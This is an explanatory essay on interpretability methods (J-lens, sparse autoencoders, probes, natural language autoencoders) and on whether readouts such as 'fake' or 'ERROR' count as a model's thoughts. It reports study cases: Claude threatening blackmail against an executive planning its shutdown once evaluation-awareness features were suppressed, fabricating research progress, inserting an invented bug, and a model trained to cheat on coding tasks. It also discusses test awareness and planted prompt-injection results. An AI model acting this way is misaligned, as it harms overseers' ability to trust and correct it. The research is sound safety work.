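# Can internal features that read as "error" or "fake" be interpreted as a language model's thoughts?

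## What is claimed when a model is said to be thinking "fake" or "error"?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. It does this through billions of arithmetic steps, which produce unlabeled numbers. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers encode. Researchers now have several methods for attaching ordinary words to patterns of activity inside a model, and some describe the result as reading the model's thoughts. Whether they are right depends partly on experiments and partly on what counts as a thought.

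*A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, reports several such words for the company's own model, Claude. When Claude processed code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the readout (the words the method gave for Claude's internal activity) contained "ERROR". When Claude processed search results planted to manipulate it, the readout contained "injection" and "fake". In a staged scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The readout contained "fake" and "fictional" early in this material, before Claude had written anything.

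The accompanying technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), describes the search-results case in more detail. An automated auditor told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about, and Claude looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor sent back fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Claude ignored these results in its reply and instead reported interpretability progress that it had made up. It is hard to see why from the transcript alone. The readout taken inside the fabricated results was full of words like "fake", "injection", "false", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests that Claude ignored the results because it had classed them as an attack.

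### How Anthropic words the claim

These words come from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which ranks words by how strongly a pattern of activity disposes the model, on average over many contexts, to say them now or later. Anthropic explains that when such a pattern is active, Claude need not be saying the word, and that the activity means "just that the word is on its mind". The method looks for things Claude could say, but according to Anthropic's post it "nevertheless uncovers Claude's internal thoughts". The post also says that in the blackmail scenario "Claude has privately noticed that the scenario is staged".

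The technical paper is more guarded in places. Its title uses the term "verbalizable representations", whereas the post calls them thoughts, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as an imperfect tool. But they also write of the model "noticing a bug" and of a window into its thought processes. Some outside readers accepted this language. Anthropic invited three commentaries, collected as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In the first, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache count the discovery of "covert thoughts" among the most extraordinary in the paper.

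The readout is a list of words, while "Claude has noticed that the scenario is staged" is a statement about something in particular. "Fake" and "fictional" do not settle what is fake, and the same word gets quite different readings across the paper. In some cases it supposedly concerns a trick that somebody is playing on Claude, or the unreality of some emails. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert an invented one, "fake" appeared on the verb "add" and supposedly concerned Claude's own next move. When a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks got an ordinary request for a credit-card number validator, "fake" appeared at the start of its answer, next to "secretly", and supposedly concerned a standing disposition to deceive. Gurnee and colleagues inferred these readings from context and may well have been right every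 time, but the readout alone does not establish them. They make the same point with another example, in which a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the three concepts are present but not how they fit together.

The interpretation matters in practice to people who test models. Before a release, they put a model into invented situations and watch what it does. If the model recognises that a situation is invented (researchers call this evaluation awareness), its good behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Whether a tester discounts a good result therefore depends on whether they take "fake" as a thought of Claude's or as a side effect of melodramatic emails. "ERROR" raises a similar problem about honesty. A coding assistant that thinks there is a bug and does not mention it has kept something from the user, but one whose activity merely differs a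 little on buggy code has only failed to find the bug.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote one of the three commentaries, expects the lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses but also to produce many false positives. The planted search results example impressed him because he would not have thought of that explanation on a first reading. If the lens suggested that a model had recognised a test without saying so, he would raise his probability that it had "by a moderate amount". That is a sensible way to treat a word on a list, and it supports a much weaker claim than that the lens "uncovers Claude's internal thoughts".

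### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This is why readouts can contain pieces such as "fak", "fict" and "hypoth", which are among the test-related tokens that Gurnee and colleagues collected. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds an activation for each token, which is a list of typically several thousand numbers.

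Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. A layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its other components work on one position at a time. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, the model can multiply the vector by a fixed matrix to score every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. The patterns of interest are in the layers between. "Claude was thinking 'fake'" is therefore shorthand for the narrower claim that the residual stream contained a certain pattern at certain tokens and layers.

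*J-Space* (2026), an explainer that appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face a week after Anthropic's post, explains that a concept such as cats or deception usually spreads over many of the numbers in an activation, and that a single unit often takes part in several unrelated computations. In many experiments, though, a concept behaves approximately like a direction. An activation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. An activation can lie a long way along the arrow or hardly at all. A feature is a direction that some method has found and that researchers treat as one unit of what the model encodes. Features can represent the part of speech of the current word, the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation, or being in an evaluation. A feature's label is the word that a person or a program attaches to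 it, and the vector itself doesn't contain that word.

Models seem to have many more features than dimensions, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. This is possible if the features' directions only have to be nearly perpendicular. A space of 5,000 dimensions has room for only 5,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly so. Features stored this way interfere little with each other if only a few are active at once. Suppose the "fake" direction and an "email" direction, both of length one, have an inner product of 0.1. An activation made of 5 units of "fake" and 3 units of "email" then gives a reading along "fake" of 5 + 3 × 0.1 = 5.3, which is close to 5. An activation with 3 units of "email" and no "fake" still gives 0.3. Because of this crosstalk, a small positive reading along a direction is weak evidence that the feature is there.

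### Five claims about "fake"

Someone who says that a model is thinking "fake" could mean at least five things, each a stronger claim than the one before.

1. The information is present. Claude's activations differ between staged and genuine emails, so that a clever enough analyst could tell the two apart from the activations alone.
2. A direction tracks it. One particular direction, the one with the label "fake", is reliably stronger when the emails are staged than when they are genuine.
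3. The model uses it. Claude's later computation draws on the "fake" direction, so that weakening the direction makes Claude act more as if the emails were real.
4. The state represents it, and so could be wrong. The activity stands for the emails' being staged, so that if it arose over a genuine but lurid email thread, Claude would have made a mistake.
5. The state is a thought of the model's. Claude takes it that this scenario is staged, as a person might believe, suspect or suppose it.

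It takes very little for information to be present in a model's activations. A careful reader can work out from the emails that they are staged, so the emails contain that information. The first layer's activations, taken together over all the tokens, therefore contain it too, but nobody would want to say that the first layer has noticed anything.

Showing that a "fake" readout tracks whether a scenario is staged requires comparing staged scenarios with real ones. A single readout from one staged scenario cannot establish this, because "fake" might come up just as readily over real emails about a real affair. Nanda wants more data on the lens's false positives, which is in effect this comparison.

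A direction can also track a condition perfectly without affecting the model's behaviour. Anthropic compares this to a scoreboard, which follows a game but has no effect on it. This is a particular concern with linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to detect a concept of their choosing. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a probe may recover information that the model encodes but never uses. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations along the direction. If the model's behaviour changes to match, the direction does affect behaviour.

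An internal state can be linked to something and affect behavior without representing that thing. To represent it, the state must also be able to be mistaken. A rash is more likely when a child has measles, and it makes the child scratch, but a rash without measles is not a false belief. It is hard to say what would make a language model's internal state correct or mistaken, and philosophers disagree about this even for animals.

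A thought also needs a complete content, such as "this scenario is staged", and the model must take some attitude to that content. A person can have the idea of forgery in mind because they believe a letter is forged, because they considered the possibility and dismissed it, or because they are reading a crime novel. A ranked list of words looks much the same in all three cases.

*J-Space* proposes three requirements for claiming to have found an internal representation of a concept: a way to identify and interpret it, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the model uses the same representation across different contexts and operations. This is a good working standard for engineers, and in the terms above it amounts to tracking plus fairly broad use. It does not cover whether the state could be wrong or who, if anyone, is thinking it.

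Anthropic's phrases ("on its mind", "internal thoughts", "privately noticed") express the strongest of the five claims, but the evidence for them varies a lot between examples. For the staged blackmail scenario, the post reports both a readout and an intervention. When the researchers switched off "fake" and related patterns, Claude sometimes did threaten blackmail. The post uses the same vocabulary for "ERROR" but reports only a readout.

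One can also accept much of the evidence without describing it in terms of thought. Nanda is convinced that models keep a kind of working memory for the intermediate results of a computation, and his group reproduced several of the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but he offers no strong opinion on the comparison with a human mind's workspace. The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel is much more critical. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he argues that the lens measures a disposition to report, spread over many contexts, and that its findings could be described as just a fairly constant transformation of internal processing into output. On that reading, "fake" in a readout means that the activation disposes the model to output "fake", and saying that the model noticed something adds nothing. Hoel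 is right about what the lens measures, but that doesn't mean the patterns do nothing else. In one of Anthropic's experiments, replacing a "spider" pattern with an "ant" pattern changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6, which a disposition to say "ant" would not explain.

### Whether anything is felt

None of the five claims is that it feels like something to be Claude while "fake" is active. The standard way to separate these questions is a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995 between two senses of "conscious". A mental state is access conscious if it is, in Block's phrase, "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and for the direct control of action, including speech. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. In the second invited commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long explain that Block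 drew the distinction because neuroscientists were using people's reports to test for consciousness. He worried that they were measuring access while believing that they were measuring experience, since someone might have an experience and forget it too quickly to report it.

Access consciousness depends on what a system can do with its information, so most researchers agree that an AI system could have it in principle. Saying that a state is access conscious is close to a demanding version of the claim that the model uses the state, one that requires the state to be available for many purposes, including report. This alone doesn't establish that the state is a thought. Block's definition applies to mental states, so it presupposes that the state has content, and whether the "fake" feature has content is one of the things in dispute.

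Gurnee and colleagues "take no position" on phenomenal consciousness. In its post, Anthropic adds that the experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences, and doubts that any experiment could settle the question. It does claim to say something substantial about access consciousness. Among the commentators, Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has yet uncovered, but remain highly uncertain whether the models feel anything. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that experience is a separate question. They expect the puzzle about it to dissipate once researchers have explained in enough detail how a system processes conscious information.

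People with almost any view of machine consciousness still have to decide what "fake" amounts to. Someone who thinks that only living cells can feel may grant that Claude believes, in a functional sense, that the emails are staged. Hoel complains that the publicity around the paper leads people to suppose that language models now lack only phenomenal consciousness. That conclusion would certainly be premature for "ERROR", because the post does not even show that Claude uses it.

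## How does a word get attached to a pattern inside a model?

A person or a program has to turn the several thousand numbers in an activation into a word like "fake", and interpretability researchers have four main ways of doing it. The four can produce different words for the same activation even when all of them work correctly, because the researcher is in effect asking a different question with each. A made-up activation with only two numbers, (2, 1), shows the arithmetic.

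### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a large one. It is meant to undo superposition by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on residual stream activations from halfway through the layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

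An activation x first goes through the encoder, which computes how active each feature is:

`f_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)`

Here e_i is a list of weights for feature i and b_i is a single number, and training sets both. The feature stays at exactly zero unless the expression on the right is positive, which for a typical activation it hardly ever is. The decoder then builds an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

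`x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F`

F is the number of features in the dictionary, c is a constant vector, and d_i is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many activations:

`‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1‖d_1‖ + f_2‖d_2‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)`

The first term is large when the approximation is bad, and the second is large when the features are very active. λ, which Templeton and colleagues set to 5, controls how much the second term counts. Multiplying each activity by the length of its direction stops the network from lowering the second term by making every f_i tiny and every d_i enormous.

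A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds the activation (2, 1) exactly, with activities of 2 and 1 and a penalty of 3λ. A dictionary that includes a direction of length 1 pointing at (2, 1) also rebuilds it exactly, with an activity of √5 and a penalty of about 2.24λ. Training therefore tends to give activations like (2, 1) their own feature if they are common, and to build them from other features if they are rare. So what counts as a single feature depends on the training text and the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

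The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and their sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

At this stage the features have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and pull out the passages that activate the feature most strongly. The label is a guess about what those passages have in common. For feature 31164353 in the largest dictionary, essentially all of the passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge, so that became its label. Nobody can read the passages for millions of features, so in practice a program usually has a language model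 write a short description of them.

Researchers then score the guess. A common method is to give a language model only the label, have it predict how active the feature will be on fresh text, and compare the predictions with the real activity. Templeton and colleagues also gave Claude 3 Opus a rubric and had it rate how well a label fitted the text at roughly 1,000 places where the feature was active. They did this for four features they had picked for being easy to interpret. The strongest activations all fitted their labels very well, and the fit worsened as the activity weakened. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

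A feature can be weakly active for several reasons. The model may be less confident that the concept is present, or the text may be about something only related to it. The sparse autoencoder may have separated two features poorly, there may be interference from other directions, or the label may be slightly wrong. Someone who finds a "fake" feature weakly active on an email thread can't tell which explanation is right from the activation value alone.

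The rubric measures specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had more difficulty measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. If an "error" feature has good specificity, its activity is decent evidence that the code has a bug. But if its sensitivity is unknown, an auditor can conclude very little when it is inactive, because the model may well have registered the bug in some other way.

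### Linear probes

A researcher using a linear probe chooses the word before looking at the model, whereas with an SAE the pattern comes first and the word later. Suppose the word is "staged". The researcher collects staged and genuine scenarios, matched as closely as possible in other respects, runs both through the model, and records the activations at one layer.

The simplest way to get a direction is to average each group and subtract one average from the other. Suppose the staged scenarios average (3, 2) and the genuine ones average (1, 1). The probe's direction is the difference, (2, 1). To read an activation, the researcher takes its inner product with that direction. The staged average gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 and the genuine average gives 3, so a natural cut-off is halfway between them, at 5.5. The activation (2, 1) gives 5, just below the cut-off, so the probe classes it as genuine.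 Logistic regression is more commonly used. It also produces one direction and one cut-off, but it searches for the ones that best separate the two groups.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used this kind of subtraction to get directions for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They took the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracted those for a matched control prompt. They used the directions to steer the model rather than to read it, but the arithmetic is the same. They chose the label "evaluation awareness", but the subtraction captures only the contrast between the two prompts, including any differences unrelated to testing.

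Probes are quick to fit and take little compute, and they suit someone who already knows what to look for. They can't find a concept that nobody thought of. Fitting a probe doesn't involve the model's later computation or its output, which is why Gurnee and colleagues call probes correlational.

### The Jacobian lens

With an SAE, the word attached to a pattern is based on the text that activates it, while with the J-lens it is based on how the pattern affects the words the model produces afterwards.

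Imagine increasing one number in an activation, at layer l and token position t, by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final-layer vectors at that position and at every later one. The ratio of the effect on one final-layer number to the size of the nudge is a partial derivative. A Jacobian matrix is the table of all these ratios, for every number at layer l and every number in the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues compute it by backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies the gradients when a model is trained, and then take an average:

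`J_l = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t over prompts, positions t and positions t' ≥ t`

Their prompts are 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, sampled from text like that used in pretraining. This gives one square matrix per layer. Researchers need to compute it only once, and can then apply it to any activation at that layer. The readout is:

`softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))`

J_l h_l is a linear estimate of what the activation h_l contributes to the final layer, using the single matrix J_l in place of all the layers between. The norm function applies the rescaling that the model uses before its output. W_U is the fixed matrix from the model's last step, with one row per token, and it gives each token a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The researcher sorts the tokens by these numbers and reads the top few. This is how "ERROR" and "fake" appeared in Anthropic's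 readouts.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the norm step. Apart from a fixed weighting of the coordinates, it divides every token's score by the same positive number, so it can't change their order. A toy case can therefore leave it out. Let the activation be (2, 1) again, and let J have the rows (0.5, 0) and (1, 1). Then:

`J h = (0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1, 1 × 2 + 1 × 1) = (1, 3)`

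Suppose the vocabulary has three words. Each word's score is the inner product of its vector with (1, 3). The last column gives the scores from the logit lens, an older method that applies W_U directly to the activation (2, 1), which is the same as setting J to the identity matrix.

| Word | Word vector | J-lens score | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fake | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| error | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
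| the | (−1, 0) | −1 | −2 |

For the same activation, the J-lens ranks "fake" first and the logit lens ranks "error" first. After the softmax, "fake" gets about 87% of the total with the J-lens and about 27% with the logit lens. The difference comes entirely from J, which represents how the later layers would, on average, transform the activation before it reached the output.

### Why the average matters

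Gurnee and colleagues explain that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word when a pattern is active with how the model uses the pattern in that prompt. Averaging across prompts is meant to keep the disposition and remove the prompt-specific use.

The toy matrix could be the average of the Jacobians from two prompts, one with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), the other with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The activation affects the "fake" coordinate in the same way in both prompts, so that connection keeps its full strength in the average. It affects the "error" coordinate in only one prompt, so that connection drops to half. In an average over a thousand prompts, a connection that occurred in just one would shrink to a thousandth of its strength.

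A high score for "fake" therefore reflects the pattern's average effect across ordinary text. It doesn't show how the model is using the pattern in a particular case.

Averaging over later positions also matters. Neel Nanda gives an example in his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves a lot of information about him at the "Jordan" token, including basketball. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear somewhere later, so a lens that covers later positions is more likely to find it. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position beat the logit lens only slightly in the quantitative tests.

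Some positions contribute much more to the average than others. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a change at each position affects each later position, and found that a small fraction of the pairs accounts for most of the total. Some of these pairs are the same or neighbouring positions, where the activation mostly prepares the next token. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones, or that many earlier ones influence. When Yan and colleagues built the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects, it got noticeably better at finding the right concepts. So a J-lens word reflects the effects of a minority of influential positions in the sample text, and the other positions add mainly noise.

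### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens works well near the output, where the residual stream is already in a form that W_U can use. Gurnee and colleagues found that it agrees closely with the J-lens in the last several layers and becomes less reliable in earlier ones, though they still call it quite useful in practice.

A third method, the tuned lens, also uses a matrix for each layer, but the matrix and a constant term are trained to make the readout match the model's actual next-token prediction as closely as possible. This makes it better at predicting the output but less useful for finding out what the model is working with before it answers. On one prompt whose answer, "red", depends on the intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars"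 and "red", but before the 58% point it produced only fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

Gurnee and colleagues tested this more systematically with six sets of prompts that required the model to work out a known intermediate concept found in neither the input nor the output. They measured how high that concept ranked in each readout. The J-lens did best on all six sets, beating the logit lens by a modest margin on two and a substantial one on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall. Ten prompts were enough to build a J-lens that beat both other lenses, and increasing the number to 1,000 brought modest gains.

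Nanda explains that a tuned lens predicts what the model will probably be representing at the end, given that it is now in a context about basketball. The prediction includes everything that tends to go along with basketball, some of which the model hasn't computed yet. The Jacobian shows what the model would be more likely to say if it had an infinitesimal amount more of the basketball pattern. Such a small change can't set off further computation, so the result is closer to what the activation currently contains.

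This is a helpful picture, but the mathematics in Yan and colleagues complicates it. They show that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution (the multidimensional bell curve), the averaged Jacobian would be exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of the model's present and future final-layer vectors. In one dimension, with h the activation and f(h) the later output, the identity is:

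`average of f′(h) = Cov(f(h), h) / Var(h)`

The left side is the average effect of a tiny nudge, and the right side is an ordinary regression slope. If the distribution is Gaussian, the two questions that Nanda contrasts have the same answer. The answers can differ when the distribution is lopsided or has heavy tails. For example, if h follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and f(h) is h², the average derivative is 2 and the regression slope is 4. Real activations are certainly not Gaussian, so the two lenses could differ for this reason. Some of the gap could also come from their targets, since the tuned lens aims at the next token and the J-lens also covers later ones.

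A J-lens word is therefore partly a summary of what is in the activation now and partly a forecast of what the model will tend to output, and the two can't be cleanly separated. Yan and colleagues also found, on the open model Qwen3-8B, that the errors from treating the later layers as linear and the activations as Gaussian are largest in the early layers. This may be why readouts from roughly the first third of a model are mostly unintelligible. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it.

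### The J-space

Every token has its own J-lens vector, which is a row of the matrix W_U J_l. In the toy case, "fake" has (1, 1), "error" has (0.5, 0) and "the" has (−0.5, 0). Their inner products with the activation (2, 1) give the same scores as before, 3, 1 and −1. A ranked list of scores can be repetitive because words with similar vectors get similar scores. To list the active concepts, Gurnee and colleagues instead look for a few J-lens vectors whose weighted sum is close to the activation.

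A model has more tokens than dimensions, so there are many ways to write any activation as a combination of J-lens vectors. The toy activation is 1 × "fake" + 2 × "error", since (1, 1) + (1, 0) = (2, 1). It is also 1 × "fake" − 2 × "the". A negative amount of "the" is hard to interpret, so Gurnee and colleagues allow only positive amounts. They also limit the number of vectors, usually to 25, because that is about how many they found active at once. They got this figure by adding vectors until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. The J-space is the set of all points that can be written within these limits.

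If the toy recipe can have only one ingredient, the best choice is 1.5 × "fake", which gives (1.5, 1.5) and accounts for 90% of the squared length of (2, 1). In Claude's real activations, by contrast, the J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain. SAE features outside the J-space mainly concern syntax and low-level bookkeeping. The words in a readout therefore describe a small part of an activation, though a part's share of the variance is a poor guide to how much it matters to the model's behaviour.

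One idea can activate several vectors, so 25 active vectors don't mean 25 separate ideas. After Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list, the readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "submarine". When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any one time. The run of "fake", "injection", "false", "fraud" and "poison" over the planted search results may therefore come from one or two concepts that lie close to many words, so it shouldn't count as five separate pieces of evidence.

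The lens can only produce single-token words, so "prompt injection" comes out as two words that a reader has to put together. Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways around this. Their template lens finds directions for about 12,700 common words by averaging activations from passages that stop just before the word would appear, then correcting for how activations vary in general. It worked about as well for four-token words as for short ones. Their oracle lens uses a trained model to propose whole phrases whose template directions add up to roughly the activation. On a piece of buggy code, the phrases at the indentation before the return statement included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". These are much more specific than "ERROR" because they identify the bug. But a second model writes these phrases, so the reader has to know how that model learned to write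 them.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a trained describer with a rebuilder. Both are language models that start as copies of the model under study. The describer, technically called the activation verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The rebuilder, or activation reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original activation. The reasoning is that if it succeeds, the text must have contained the information in the activation.

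Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the describer a fixed prompt that asks it to explain a vector. One token in that prompt is a placeholder, and they replace its usual input vector with the activation. The describer then writes its text as any language model would. The rebuilder is cut off at the layer that the activation came from. It reads the text, and a final learned step converts its activation at the last token into a guess at the original. Writing h for the activation, z for the text and ĥ(z) for the rebuilder's guess, the loss is:

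`average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²`

The rebuilder learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement, because a choice of words can't be adjusted smoothly. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that helped the rebuilder guess the activation more accurately more likely. A penalty keeps the text from drifting too far from normal language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the pair's performance by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the rebuilder always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is always exactly right.

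The loss doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. In early experiments that started from plain copies of the model, some runs began producing garbled text while the fraction of variance explained kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with imitation. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The describer learns to write such lists from activations, and the rebuilder learns to reconstruct the activations from the lists. This alone brings the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

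The prompt for the imitation stage instructs Opus 4.5 to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. Opus 4.5 has only the passage, with no access to any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, and they observe that the style of the resulting lists persists through later training. When an NLA describes an activation in the language of suspicion or planning, some of that language may therefore come from how Opus 4.5 describes a language model's thinking. The content can still be right, but the phrasing is poor evidence that the activation is a thought.

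Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests to check whether the descriptions are informative. In each, they knew what an activation should contain and checked whether a grader could recover it from the description. Scores rose during training for all three models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so it already had most of its ability after the imitation stage. That NLA also had the lowest fraction of variance explained of the three but did best on four of the five tests, which suggests that good reconstruction and informative text are only loosely related across models. As the researchers acknowledge, a language model that only read the original passage would probably do well on all five tests. The tests are useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show that NLAs find anything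 a careful reader would miss.

Two language models that train together could develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carries information. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. These changes reduced the quality of reconstruction only slightly, so the rebuilder seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. However, the descriptions contain many false statements about the passage the model was reading, and the rate of these statements stayed roughly flat during training.

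Later work makes the link between training and usefulness look even weaker. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs could reveal knowledge a model was not expressing, identify whether a hint had misled it, and catch it silently making something up. Performance improved on every test early in training, but longer training made it worse on some. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, respond by scoring descriptions separately on how much information can be recovered from them, whether the context supports their claims, and how well they are written. That seems wise, since the training loss measures none of these directly.

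NLAs also take a lot of compute. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one for the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement stage alone took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. Each description of a single activation is about 500 tokens long. The J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per activation, plus the model's existing output step.

### What each label rests on

Suppose that all four methods attach "fake" to the same pattern. The SAE label means that the texts that activated the pattern most strongly involved fakes. The probe shows that the pattern is stronger in a researcher's staged examples than in the genuine ones. The J-lens word means that, on average, the pattern pushes the model towards saying "fake". The NLA's description means that another network could approximately rebuild the activation from a text containing "fake". Each of these findings would be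 more likely if the model took the scenario to be staged, but each could also be true if it didn't.

Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment in which two kinds of label gave different results. They gave Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was written in Python, and did the same with verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. The J-lens score for the imagined property typically rose by several standard deviations. A probe for the same property, built by subtracting averages and with its J-space component removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline, whereas real examples of the property moved it by three to six. The reverse also happened when a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. Python was, so to speak, on Claude's mind, though Claude had not mistaken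 the JavaScript for Python, and "fake" could be on its mind in the same way when it reads some emails.

Researchers can also use one method to find a direction and another to label it. Many have named SAE features by the tokens they promote. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the J-lens to a direction in two ways, writing it as a sparse combination of J-lens vectors and ranking all tokens. This check is easy and probably underused. If the passages that activate a feature are all buggy code, but the words it promotes are "however" and "unfortunately", then the label "error" fairly describes those passages but is misleading about the feature's effect on the output.

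The connection between word and pattern is hardest to establish with NLAs. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction shows only that a description is sufficient to identify an activation, and that the description can still be wrong about what the activation does. At the extreme, a describer could write "banana" whenever it got the activation (2, 1), and a rebuilder that had learned the code would score perfectly. The paraphrasing and translation tests make such an arbitrary code unlikely, but they don't rule out a milder version, in which a description has the right general theme and the rebuilder has learned to use its false details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) accordingly evaluates the faithfulness of each claim separately, rather than treating a good reconstruction as proof that a whole paragraph is faithful.

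Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods have little in common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported their NLA descriptions, but the descriptions were often more specific than any feature, so the features support the theme of a description better than its details. Nanda counts the agreement between the J-lens and NLAs on evaluation awareness as some corroboration, but expects the two to be correlated anyway because both rely on how the model's vocabulary is laid out in its activations. A probe trained on well-matched staged and genuine scenarios would be a more independent check on a J-lens readout of "fake" than an NLA description that also contains the word.

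## When does the attached word misdescribe the pattern?

Researchers usually check an SAE feature's label by measuring how well a language model can use the label to predict where the feature will be active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score is evidence that the network has learned the feature by running the same check on networks that had learned nothing.

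They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained SAEs on the normal models and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each one. Llama then predicted, from the label alone, whether the highlighted tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The check did produce low scores, close to chance, when the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's usual input vector.

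A random network still gives each token a consistent input vector, so an SAE can find a direction that is active on one word, and a label like "the word 'fake'" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, while most features in the random ones stayed tied to one token or a few. Training therefore does produce more abstract features, but the label score doesn't reflect this difference. The scores did separate trained from random networks better in the smaller Pythia models, and earlier studies also found a clear difference in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess games. Still, an "error" feature with a high score may just be active on the word "error", whether or not the text contains a bug.

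### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They started with artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers made by adding about 20 features from a known set of 3,200. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. One of the three closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every activation, found 99.9%.

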